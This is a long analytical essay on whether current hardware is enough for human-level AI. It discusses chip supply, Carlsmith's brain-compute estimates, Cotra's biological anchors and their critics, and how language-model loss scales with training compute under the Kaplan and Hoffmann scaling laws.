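These numbers weaken Erdil's argument that the world has far too few chips. If one H100 could do a person's work, replacing America's remote workers would take 14 million to 43 million H100s, depending on utilisation. At its latest rate, Nvidia would sell that many in nine months to a little over two years. Buyers want most of those chips for other things, and no H100 can yet do a whole job. But if software made that possible, chip production would not delay the replacement of remote workers by decades.

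Nvidia is also preparing to make many more chips. By the end of October, it had committed $390 billion to supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). It expects to spend $203 billion of this in the financial year ending in January 2028.

### How much could go into one run

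OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its $5 billion research compute budget in 2024 on final training runs, according to Denain and Wu's figures, and the rest on experiments and other development work. Serving users is an additional cost, and it can be large. Meta told investors that its Muse models are "very compute-intensive to run", although it expects to cut the cost of running them more than tenfold within a year.

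A company that believed one enormous run would produce human-level AI could therefore move a lot of hardware to it without waiting for new data centres. The table shows how far this could go, assuming that chips reach 35% of their peak speed and that $1 buys 10¹⁸ FLOP:

| What goes into the run | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| The largest known data centre for 100 days | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 9 |
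| A whole research budget of $5 billion | 5 × 10²⁷ | 10 |
| Half of one quarter's Nvidia data-centre sales, for 100 days | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 29 |

The last row is unrealistic for now, because the chips belong to many companies and sit in many places, and a training run needs them to exchange data constantly. The second and third are feasible for a rich company, but it would have to give up nearly all its experiments, which are how developers find out what is worth training. It would also have no budget left if the run failed.

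Concentrating hardware therefore quickly gains about one order of magnitude of computation, or one and a half at a stretch. That is enough if human-level AI needs ten times more computation than Grok 4, but it makes little difference if Besiroglu is right that the missing abilities will take another nine orders of magnitude.

Better algorithms could add much more. Cotra estimated that training with 2020 algorithms would take from about 10³² FLOP, if AI could learn from short tasks, to 10³⁷, if it needed very long ones. If algorithms improved tenfold a year for six years, the lower figure would fall to 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of what Grok 4 used. If they improved threefold a year, it would fall to 1.4 × 10²⁹, ten times the largest run in the table. The higher figure would be out of reach at either rate. Anyone using Cotra's method to argue that existing hardware is enough has to believe both that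 algorithms have improved very quickly and that AI can learn long jobs from short tasks.

### Hardware without the algorithm

Heavy spending is weak evidence that companies have nearly enough computing power for human-level AI. They buy chips because they expect to make money from them, and they can do that with AI well short of human level. Amazon justified its plans by the growth of its cloud business. Fitzgerald counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when presenting its results, and found no mentions from Amazon or Alphabet. Meta does give "personal superintelligence" as an aim, but that isn't evidence of how much computation it will take.

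The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, as investors worried about rising AI costs, according to Finance.ua. This is weak evidence about how much computing power human-level AI needs, because investors care about profits and a company can lose money on a technology that works.

Rapid growth in compute can be a reason for pessimism about AI progress. In 2018 OpenAI showed that the computing power used in the largest AI projects was doubling every few months, and many people took this as a sign that very capable systems would come sooner. Garfinkel pointed out in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (revised 2019) that the opposite conclusion was just as reasonable. If researchers had been using more computation than anybody realised to achieve the same progress, each unit of computation was achieving less. He added that people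 in other fields usually worry when research spending rises quickly, as in the drug industry, where companies spend ever more without finding new drugs any faster.

Garfinkel expected progress to slow fairly soon, with disappointing results. Language models have since improved enormously, so his forecast has held up poorly. But his reasoning still applies to spending in 2026. Doubling investment is encouraging only to the extent that abilities grow with it, and investment figures can't show whether they do.

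Garfinkel also described what a better argument would need. It would have to estimate the minimum computation for human-level AI from something other than the spending trend, such as the brain, and show that developers will reach that amount before growth in compute runs out. It would also have to show that having the computation is almost enough to build the system. He doubted that anybody could make all of this convincing.

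If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, developers have already trained models with more computation than a brain performs in a human lifetime. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla used 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2022, over half the lifetime total, and the largest training runs have since used hundreds of times the lifetime total. None has produced a system that everyone accepts as human-level, so the comparison is poor evidence that a lifetime's computation is almost enough.

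One likely reason is that current models learn less from each example than people do. Cannell estimates that an adult has taken in the equivalent of roughly a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from all sources, whereas GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion. People also learn by seeing, moving and trying things, so these figures somewhat overstate how efficiently they learn. Still, a lifetime of brain computation is enough for a person because of how brains learn. A less efficient way of learning may need thousands of times more computation, and the comparison with the brain can't show how much more.

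People who think existing hardware is enough can reasonably reply that plentiful computation helps researchers find better algorithms. Cannell argued that good ideas in machine learning are common but expensive to test. Before 2012, many researchers regarded neural networks as a curiosity. AlexNet changed their minds, mostly by running known methods on graphics chips, and a year later DeepMind was using similar networks to play Atari games. Byrnes, who thinks important ideas are still missing, noted that researchers run far more experiments on small groups of chips than on the largest ones, so a start-up or a university could well make the discovery.

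Today's hardware could support many experiments that each use a human lifetime's worth of training, or about 10²⁴ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, the largest known data centre performs that much computation about every 32 minutes. Each experiment would take much longer than that, but by running many in parallel the data centre could complete about 45 a day, or more than 16,000 a year. If some way of learning is as efficient as the brain's and its advantage is visible at that scale, researchers could try a great many candidates to find it.

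The search would be much slower if the most important methods help only at large scale, as Erdil argues and the transformer experiments suggest. If a new method had to be tested at the size of Grok 4, the same data centre could test only about 33 ideas a year, at around $500 million each. Existing hardware would then be enough to run a human-level system, and perhaps to train one, but finding the right algorithm could still take many years.

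## What the human brain and evolution suggest about the amount needed

The human brain is the only thing known to do all the work expected of human-level AI, so most estimates of the compute required begin with it. These estimates are difficult because neuroscientists don't know how much of what happens inside a brain matters for thinking, and because the compute needed to run a brain is a poor guide to the compute needed to produce one. Joseph Carlsmith worked on the first problem, and Ajeya Cotra used his figures to work on the second.

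### Four ways to count a brain's operations

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) looked for a computing speed that would be enough to do any mental task people can do, given the right software. He did not try to find the lowest such speed. He compares this to counting the bricks in the only bridge across a river. The count gives a number of bricks that is enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

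His main method counts the signals that neurons send each other. He assumes that each synapse passes on a signal somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second, and allows 1 to 100 FLOP per signal:

> 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

One operation covers the simplest model, in which a signal adds a fixed amount to the total that determines whether the next neuron fires. The rest allows for complications. Carlsmith also allows 100 to a million FLOP/s for computing when each of about 10¹¹ neurons fires, which gives the same range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks learning probably fits within that range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. Brains also signal in other ways, but most are slower, less precise or less common, and he expects them to add little.

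Carlsmith's second method starts with the computing power used by software that does the same job as part of the brain, then scales it up to the whole brain. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith guesses that matching human accuracy would take 100 times as much, and that the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain then gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls these guesses "very made-up", and more extreme ones widen the range considerably.

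Estimates based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, agree even less. Moravec estimated that it performs 10⁹ calculations a second, assuming that it only detects edges and motion. It does more than that, and neural networks that predict its output use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Scaling up to the whole brain multiplies either figure by a thousand to a million.

The third method uses the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. That allows 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erases 8 bits, or 10¹⁹ if it erases as many as today's circuits do. The brain may not work like such a computer, so Carlsmith doesn't treat this as a strict ceiling, but several experts told him the true figure was far below it.

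The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Christiano thought the brain moves it no faster than one V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. AI Impacts, a research group, compared the brain with supercomputers and got a much higher figure. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

| Method | Estimate for the whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
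| Visual cortex, from an image classifier | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Retina, from Moravec's figure | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, from neural networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy limit | at most 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ |
| Communication, compared with one chip | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%. These estimates still allow a nearly even chance that the answer is above 10¹⁵. He also warned that he is not a neuroscientist and that the thirty or so experts he consulted may lean towards low figures.

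Apart from the energy limit, only estimates based on neural networks that imitate the retina exceed 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At the late-2026 price of 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, running at that speed costs about $1,100 an hour. This is too expensive to match the cost of human labor, but hundreds or thousands of times less than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures imply.

### How much happens inside one neuron

Carlsmith's estimate allows 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which is the easiest part of it to challenge. A neuron collects its inputs on branching fibres called dendrites. In simple models the dendrites just add up the inputs, but in real neurons, inputs that arrive close together on one branch can strengthen each other, so a single neuron may do the work of a small network.

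In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) tested how large an artificial network must be to imitate a single neuron. They fed a wide variety of inputs to a detailed computer simulation of one large neuron from a rat's cortex, then trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when it would fire. Good predictions required a network with five to eight layers. When they removed the simulated neuron's NMDA receptors, which let nearby inputs reinforce each other, a single hidden layer was enough, so the extra layers were needed to capture a real property of neurons.

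Carlsmith had seen an early version of this work and noted that it could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. With 10¹¹ neurons, that is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s each, or 10,000 times the most he had allowed per neuron. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their figure of a million operations per signal on research of this kind.

But the size of a network that copies a neuron only shows how much computation is enough to copy it. A general-purpose network has to learn the neuron's behaviour by trial and error, and a formula better suited to neurons might need much less. *The ELM Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model, with built-in memories that fade at different speeds. It matched the same simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 parameters, where the earlier network had used millions. If each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, the new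 model needs about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, which is 500 times less than 10¹⁰.

Multiplying by every neuron in the brain exaggerates the total further, because the simulated cell is among the largest and most elaborate types. About four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with only a few inputs. The cerebral cortex has about 16 billion neurons, which at 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s each would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about three times the top of Carlsmith's main range.

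Even this much computing power may be more than is needed, because the model reproduces the timing of each signal and nobody knows how much of that precision the brain uses. Carlsmith suggests that his own main method, if applied to a computer, might overstate what the computer can do.

The requirement could also be higher, because both studies copied a simulation instead of a living cell, and neither included learning. If a model of the brain had to update every synapse each millisecond instead of only when a signal arrives, it would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at one operation per update. A figure in that range is a reasonable high estimate, but 10²¹ is much harder to defend now that a far smaller model has copied the same neuron.

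### From running a brain to training one

All these figures describe an adult brain that has finished most of its learning. An AI system has to be trained first, which takes far more computation than running it. Scott Alexander, a writer who reviewed Cotra's report in *Biological Anchors*, gives the example of GPT-3, which runs on a medium-sized computer but would have taken tens to hundreds of years to train on the same machine.

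Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated training compute by multiplying three numbers:

> training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points

Cotra expected a transformative model to use 10¹⁶ FLOP to process as much data as a person can handle in a second. That is ten times her central figure for the brain, because she thought engineered designs would probably be less efficient than evolved ones.

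The number of data points depends on the model's size. Judging by existing neural networks, a model that ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Cotra then extended a pattern from smaller models, in which the number of data points is roughly 1,700 × N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters. That gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or about two per parameter.

The remaining number, the experience needed per data point, is the effective horizon length. The total compute scales in proportion to it, because the model has to run for that long before it is clear whether a small change improved it. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the formula gives 2 × 10³² FLOP. With a horizon of one year, it gives 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, a million times more, for a model of the same size. Cotra combined ranges for each input instead of using single values, and her medians are somewhat lower than these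 figures.

One of her examples is a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People typically need several hours of play to learn a game well, and she assumed a horizon of one hour. She also assumed a model larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and a speed of 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at her 2020 price. She thought this cost explained why nobody had trained such a model.

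In this formula, larger models also need more data, so an error in the brain estimate produces a proportionally larger error in the training estimate. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵, a 100-fold increase, training takes about 4,000 times as much computation.

### How long the horizon has to be

Cotra's case for a long horizon starts from how slowly models learn. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet GPT-3 was much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. A system that could replace people would have to learn new skills on the job as efficiently as they do. Evolution gave people that ability by selecting among animals over whole lifetimes of months or years. Cotra thought training a model to learn well might need feedback over similar periods.

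She also gave several reasons why it might not. People can reward a model straight away for behaviour they expect to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A long decision can be a chain of short reasoning steps, and a model can learn each step separately. Some long-term skills may also be simple once a model has the short-term ones. Games of the team strategy game Dota 2 last about 20 minutes or more, but OpenAI's program beat people with a horizon of about two minutes, mostly because it was excellent at fast fighting.

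Most jobs mix short skills and long ones, and the computation needed depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra tried a simple rule in which a fixed share of the training goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what is left goes to skills ten times longer, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80%, but 4.4 years if it is 20%, and training then takes about 150,000 times as much computation. Cotra was very unsure what the mixture would be. She thought different intuitions about it were an important reason the people she spoke to disagreed about when transformative AI would arrive.

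### The six anchors

Cotra made six estimates, which she called anchors because each starts from a biological quantity. Three use the formula above with short, medium and long horizons, centred on 32 seconds, nine hours and one year.

The genome anchor also uses the formula with a long horizon, but the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might find a similar shortcut. Cotra doubted it. A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's, so if the shortcut worked, training a model to learn video games quickly would have cost less than $3 million in 2020, and researchers would probably have done it already.

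The other two anchors are based on total amounts of computation rather than on the formula. One is the computation a brain does in a human lifetime, which Cotra multiplied by about a thousand because machines learn much less efficiently than children. The other is the computation done by all nervous systems over the history of animal evolution.

The table gives her medians for 2020 algorithms and the probability she assigned to each anchor. The last two columns divide the medians by the gain from six years of algorithmic progress, at threefold and tenfold a year.

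| Anchor | Probability | Median, FLOP | After threefold a year | After tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 10²² |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 10²⁵ |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 4 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 4 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10³⁵ | 10³² |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 1.4 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁵ |
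| More than any of these | 10% | – | – | – |

Epoch AI's summary gives slightly different figures. It puts the short-horizon median at 10³² and the long-horizon median at 10³⁷, and it swaps the probabilities of those two anchors.

Cotra also used the absence of transformative AI as evidence against low computing requirements. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. Companies could easily have afforded more, so if that much computation were enough, somebody would probably have built transformative AI already. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and treated those up to 10²⁷ as less likely. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

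The same step works with 2026 figures. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year, that is equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, well above the lifetime anchor's median. If they improved tenfold a year, it is equivalent to 5 × 10³² FLOP, which also exceeds the short-horizon median, by a factor of 50. Since no system is yet generally agreed to be human-level, Cotra's own reasoning now makes her lowest anchors less likely.

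The faster algorithms have improved, the more effective compute developers have already used without reaching human level, and the higher the requirement must be in 2020 terms. This is a problem for people who expect better algorithms to make up for a shortage of chips. The evidence is weaker than these calculations suggest, because the efficiency gains were measured mostly on language tests and may not apply to long tasks. Developers may also have had enough compute but trained on the wrong things.

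### Evolution as an upper limit

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so it seems reasonable that engineers could do it with the same amount of computation or less. Cotra calculated the amount from the length of time animals have had neurons and the computation going on in their nervous systems at any moment. Most animals have been tiny, so she took the nematode, a small worm, as the average ancestor. She assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at a time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP/s:

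> 10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

By this measure, Grok 4's training amounts to 50 seconds of evolution.

Most of evolution's computation did little to produce intelligence. The number of worms, for example, depends on the food supply, and a far smaller population might have evolved just as well. Animals' survival also depends largely on luck, which makes it a very noisy measure of intelligence, whereas engineers can test for the abilities they want. Cotra pointed out that AlphaStar used less computation than evolution used in a second, so by this comparison it should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals.

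Because of this waste, the evolution anchor is a poor estimate of what engineers need. A pessimist can use it only to argue that the requirement might be that large, and Cotra gave the anchor a 10% weight. It works better as an upper limit, though there are doubts about that too.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that the total covers only nervous systems. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment. Cotra expected training environments to need much less computation than the models in them, which is plausible for a large model playing a simple game. But in her estimate the average ancestor's nervous system runs at 10,000 FLOP/s, and even a very crude simulation of the soil around a worm would need more than that. The objection is therefore strong against a literal replay of evolution,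 but it matters less if engineers can start with brains larger than a worm's.

The evolution of intelligence on Earth may also have been lucky. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligent beings can only look back on a history in which intelligence evolved. If it took a trillion planets to produce one such history, people would still find themselves on the successful planet, and the computation done on Earth would be a small part of the total needed. Shulman and Bostrom reply in part that fairly clever animals, including octopuses and crows, evolved several times, so luck can't explain every step. But human intelligence evolved only once, so luck could still explain the last step. They also gave a wide range for the computation evolution required, from about 10³⁸ to 10⁵¹ FLOP.

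### Whether biology is a guide at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, rejects the whole approach. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He notes that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks comparing operations is no better. Moravec made that comparison in 1988 and wrongly expected human-level machines by about 2010.

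Yudkowsky also questions what it means to state the requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms. Those algorithms might need an absurd amount of computation to reach human level, or might never reach it, while the method that eventually works might need very little. He does suggest that the computation needed for training should fall somewhere between the amount used by evolution, which finds good designs by chance, and the amount used in childhood, when a brain learns as much as it can from each experience. He expects new methods to move AI towards the lower end, closer to childhood.

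One reply is that the efficiency of human technology does bear some relation to nature's. Christiano compared a range of human technologies with their natural counterparts, and Cotra used his results. The human versions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. If AI follows the same pattern, the brain is a rough guide to the computing power needed, and people who expect a design much more efficient than the brain need a special reason.

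Thinking doesn't seem to follow one pattern, though, since by Erdil's figures the speed advantage of computers over people varies enormously from task to task. Cotra's framework also implied that the AI models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. She saw no obvious conflict with the evidence, but it is hard to say what evidence would have conflicted, because GPT-3 could write a fluent paragraph but could not have run a maze.

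Yudkowsky is right that biology can't be used to work out precisely how much computing power human-level AI needs. His objection weakens any claim that human-level AI must be close because the largest training runs have passed some estimate based on biology. But it doesn't support the view that far more computing power is needed than current spending suggests, since he expects new methods to let training use less.

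### What so wide a range is good for

Cotra's combined estimate gives some probability to every amount from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. A forum post, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, praises her report but argues that it shouldn't make anyone much surer of when AI will arrive. She used single guesses for hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending to convert FLOP into dates, so her forecast leaves out the uncertainty in all three. The post's author thought before 2020 that AI was 10 to 100 years away, and still thought so after reading her report.

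The author also considered Cotra's hardware forecast too optimistic. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years for fifty years, when it had recently been halving about every 3.5. Over fifty years, the first rate makes computation a million times cheaper and the second only 20,000 times. A commenter replied that specialised chips might make the price of AI training fall faster than that of computing in general, and that more uncertainty makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones. The commenter's view has held up better, since *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective, puts Cotra's dates about twenty years too late.

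Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the anchors useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he uses them to set limits on the date. He had argued elsewhere that even the more expensive anchors would probably become affordable this century. The forum post responds that this depends on the same optimistic hardware forecast, and that the evolution anchor remains unaffordable under Cotra's conservative assumptions.

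The range is more useful for comparing the requirement with current spending than for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Cotra gave a 65% probability to the medium-horizon anchor or one that requires more computing power. If algorithms have improved threefold a year for six years, the medium-horizon median is about 80,000 times Grok 4's training compute and would cost $40 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. If they have improved tenfold a year, it is 60 times Grok 4's and would cost $30 billion, less than Amazon spent on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026. Both estimates use the same assumptions about the brain and the horizon, and differ only in how fast algorithms have improved.

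## How prediction error falls as training compute grows

Besides making estimates from brains and animals, researchers can measure machines directly by training many models with different amounts of computation and recording how well each one predicts text.

A language model reads a passage and gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate its loss, researchers look at the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and average the logarithm over a large body of text:

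> loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

Loss is measured in nats. At a loss of 3 nats, a model typically gives the right token about a 1-in-20 chance, and at 2 nats about 1 in 7. A loss of zero would mean predicting every token correctly with complete certainty. No model can do that, because a letter that begins "I have just come back from" could continue with many different places.

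A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to such measurements, relating loss to compute, model size or data.

### A million times the compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, produced the first widely used set of these laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They also varied the shape of the networks, which made surprisingly little difference. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The loss depended much more on the number of parameters, the amount of text and the total computation.

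When they divided the computation between model size and data in what they thought was the best way, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude. Doubling the compute lowered the loss by 3.4%, and ten times the compute lowered it by 11%. Halving the loss takes far more:

> (compute ratio)^0.05 = 2, so compute ratio = 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000

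Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that people had misread these results. The published graphs show a straight falling line, which looks like steady progress because both axes are logarithmic. The compute axis covers many orders of magnitude, while the loss axis covers about half of one. Ord defined accuracy as one divided by the loss, which means that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the computation it needs grows that fast. He called the laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

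Ord also argued that better algorithms do not change this. He used Epoch AI's estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of three each year. That lowers the constant in the formula but does not change the exponent, so halving the loss still takes a million times more compute. On Kaplan's exponent, algorithmic progress at this rate would take nearly thirteen years to halve the loss if hardware did not grow.

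If this were the right measure, scaling would be hopeless, because a million times Grok 4's training compute would cost about $500 trillion at late-2026 prices, several times the world's yearly economic output.

But Kaplan and colleagues did not expect their law to hold that far. They pointed out that loss must eventually level off because language is partly unpredictable. They also found that their laws for compute and data contradicted each other at about 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take an order of magnitude, and a loss of about 1.7 nats, so at least one law had to fail by then. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times that much compute.

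They also described a thought experiment that weakens Ord's choice of measure. Suppose somebody adds a string of random tokens to every passage in the test. No model can predict them, so every model's loss rises by the same amount, although none has become worse at language. This makes halving the total loss even harder. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the gap between a model's loss and the unavoidable part of the loss would be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small fall in it might mean a much better model.

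### A floor under the loss

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that unavoidable part into the formula. Their team at DeepMind trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted:

> L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes A/N^a as the error from having too few parameters to represent every pattern in language, and B/D^b as the error from having seen too little text. Their sum is the reducible loss. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

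To find out how reducible loss falls with compute, one has to work out the best way to divide the compute between size and data. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C = 6ND, where C is training compute. For a fixed C, making the model 1% larger means using 1% less data. At the best split, the gain from the first exactly cancels the loss from the second, which happens when:

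> a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed proportion and fall at the same rate as compute grows. Combining this with C = 6ND gives N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and D ∝ C^(a/(a+b)). Putting either back into its term gives:

> L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

With the published values, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.154. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 90 times as much compute (2^(1/0.154)).

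Hoffmann's published values contained errors. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the position and colour of dots in one of Hoffmann's graphs and refitted the formula. Hoffmann's fitting software stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed. It also produced error ranges so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding the data exponent to 0.28 made the printed formula fit even worse.

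| Fit | Floor E | a | b | Exponent of reducible loss | Compute to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.154 | 91 times |
| The same, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 0.155 | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 0.178 | 49 times |

The corrected fit also agrees better with the rest of Hoffmann's evidence. It implies an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which DeepMind used for its model Chinchilla, whereas the original fit implied about 70.

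### The same curve from two zero points

The factors of a million and 49 differ mostly because they come from measuring a similar curve from different zero points, just as halving a temperature means one thing in Celsius and another in kelvin. The table gives the loss that each law predicts, using the corrected values for Hoffmann's formula.

| Training compute, FLOP | Total loss, Kaplan and colleagues | Total loss, corrected Hoffmann formula | Reducible part of the latter |
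|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.32 | 3.49 | 1.67 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.64 | 2.55 | 0.74 |
| 10²² | 2.10 | 2.14 | 0.32 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.66 | 1.96 | 0.14 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.22 | 1.86 | 0.05 |

Between 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, the two laws predict losses that differ by 5% or less. This agreement is partly luck, because the teams used different text and divided it into tokens differently. Under the corrected formula, increasing compute 49-fold from 10²⁰ FLOP halves the reducible loss but lowers the total loss by only 14%. Kaplan's law predicts a similar fall in total loss of 18%.

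The laws diverge at larger scales, where Kaplan's law predicts a loss below Hoffmann's floor. If there is a floor, halving the total loss is the wrong target. Under the corrected formula, no amount of training compute could lower a model's loss from 2.55 nats to 1.28.

The floor also explains why Hoffmann's loss curve is not quite straight on logarithmic axes. Ord noticed this bend and concluded that scaling was even worse than Kaplan had found, but any power law with a constant added to it bends this way, and subtracting the constant makes the line straight. With each tenfold increase in compute, the reducible part of the loss falls by the same percentage but makes up less of the total. On the corrected formula, the slope of total loss corresponds to an exponent of about 0.085 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 0.013 at 10²⁴.

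Hoffmann and colleagues reported another irregularity that the floor does not explain. The best model size grew slightly more slowly at high compute than their formula predicted, so they thought they might still be recommending models that are too large.

A comparison of two DeepMind models supports the use of reducible loss. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same training compute, but Gopher had 280 billion parameters, while Chinchilla had 70 billion and trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla's prediction error on ordinary web pages was 3.5% lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. A small fall in total loss can therefore accompany a large improvement in exam scores, although Chinchilla also used a better training method.

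### What remains of Ord's argument

Even when error is measured from the floor, each improvement costs far more than the last. This table starts from a run the size of Grok 4's and uses the late-2026 price of 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The lower figures come from the corrected fit and the higher ones from Hoffmann's unrounded values.

| Times the reducible loss halves | Compute, as a multiple of Grok 4's | Cost of the run |
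|---|---|---|
| Once | 49 to 88 | $24–44 billion |
| Twice | 2,400 to 7,700 | $1.2–3.9 trillion |
| Three times | 120,000 to 680,000 | $60–340 trillion |

Any one of the four largest buyers of data-centre hardware could pay to halve prediction error once, but halving it a second time would cost more than all four together plan to invest in 2026. With today's chips and algorithms, current spending can therefore pay for at most one more halving.

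Past models give some idea of how much a model improves when its reducible loss is halved. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. An increase of that size roughly halves the reducible loss, if developers divide the compute well. Ord agrees that each step brought a very noticeable improvement, but he objects that 70 times the resources ought to do so. According to Transformer, releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require companies to expand their computing capacity tenfold each year, which is unrealistic, while releasing one every three years would require nearly fivefold yearly growth, which might be feasible.

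Algorithmic progress matters much more on this measure. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they deliver a gain of 49 to 88 times in about four years without any new hardware. If they improve tenfold a year, the same gain takes less than two years. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) treats such gains as necessary for further progress, because each halving needs about six doublings of compute and someone has to make those doublings affordable. Ord's point about the constant still applies, because the next halving will need just as many doublings.

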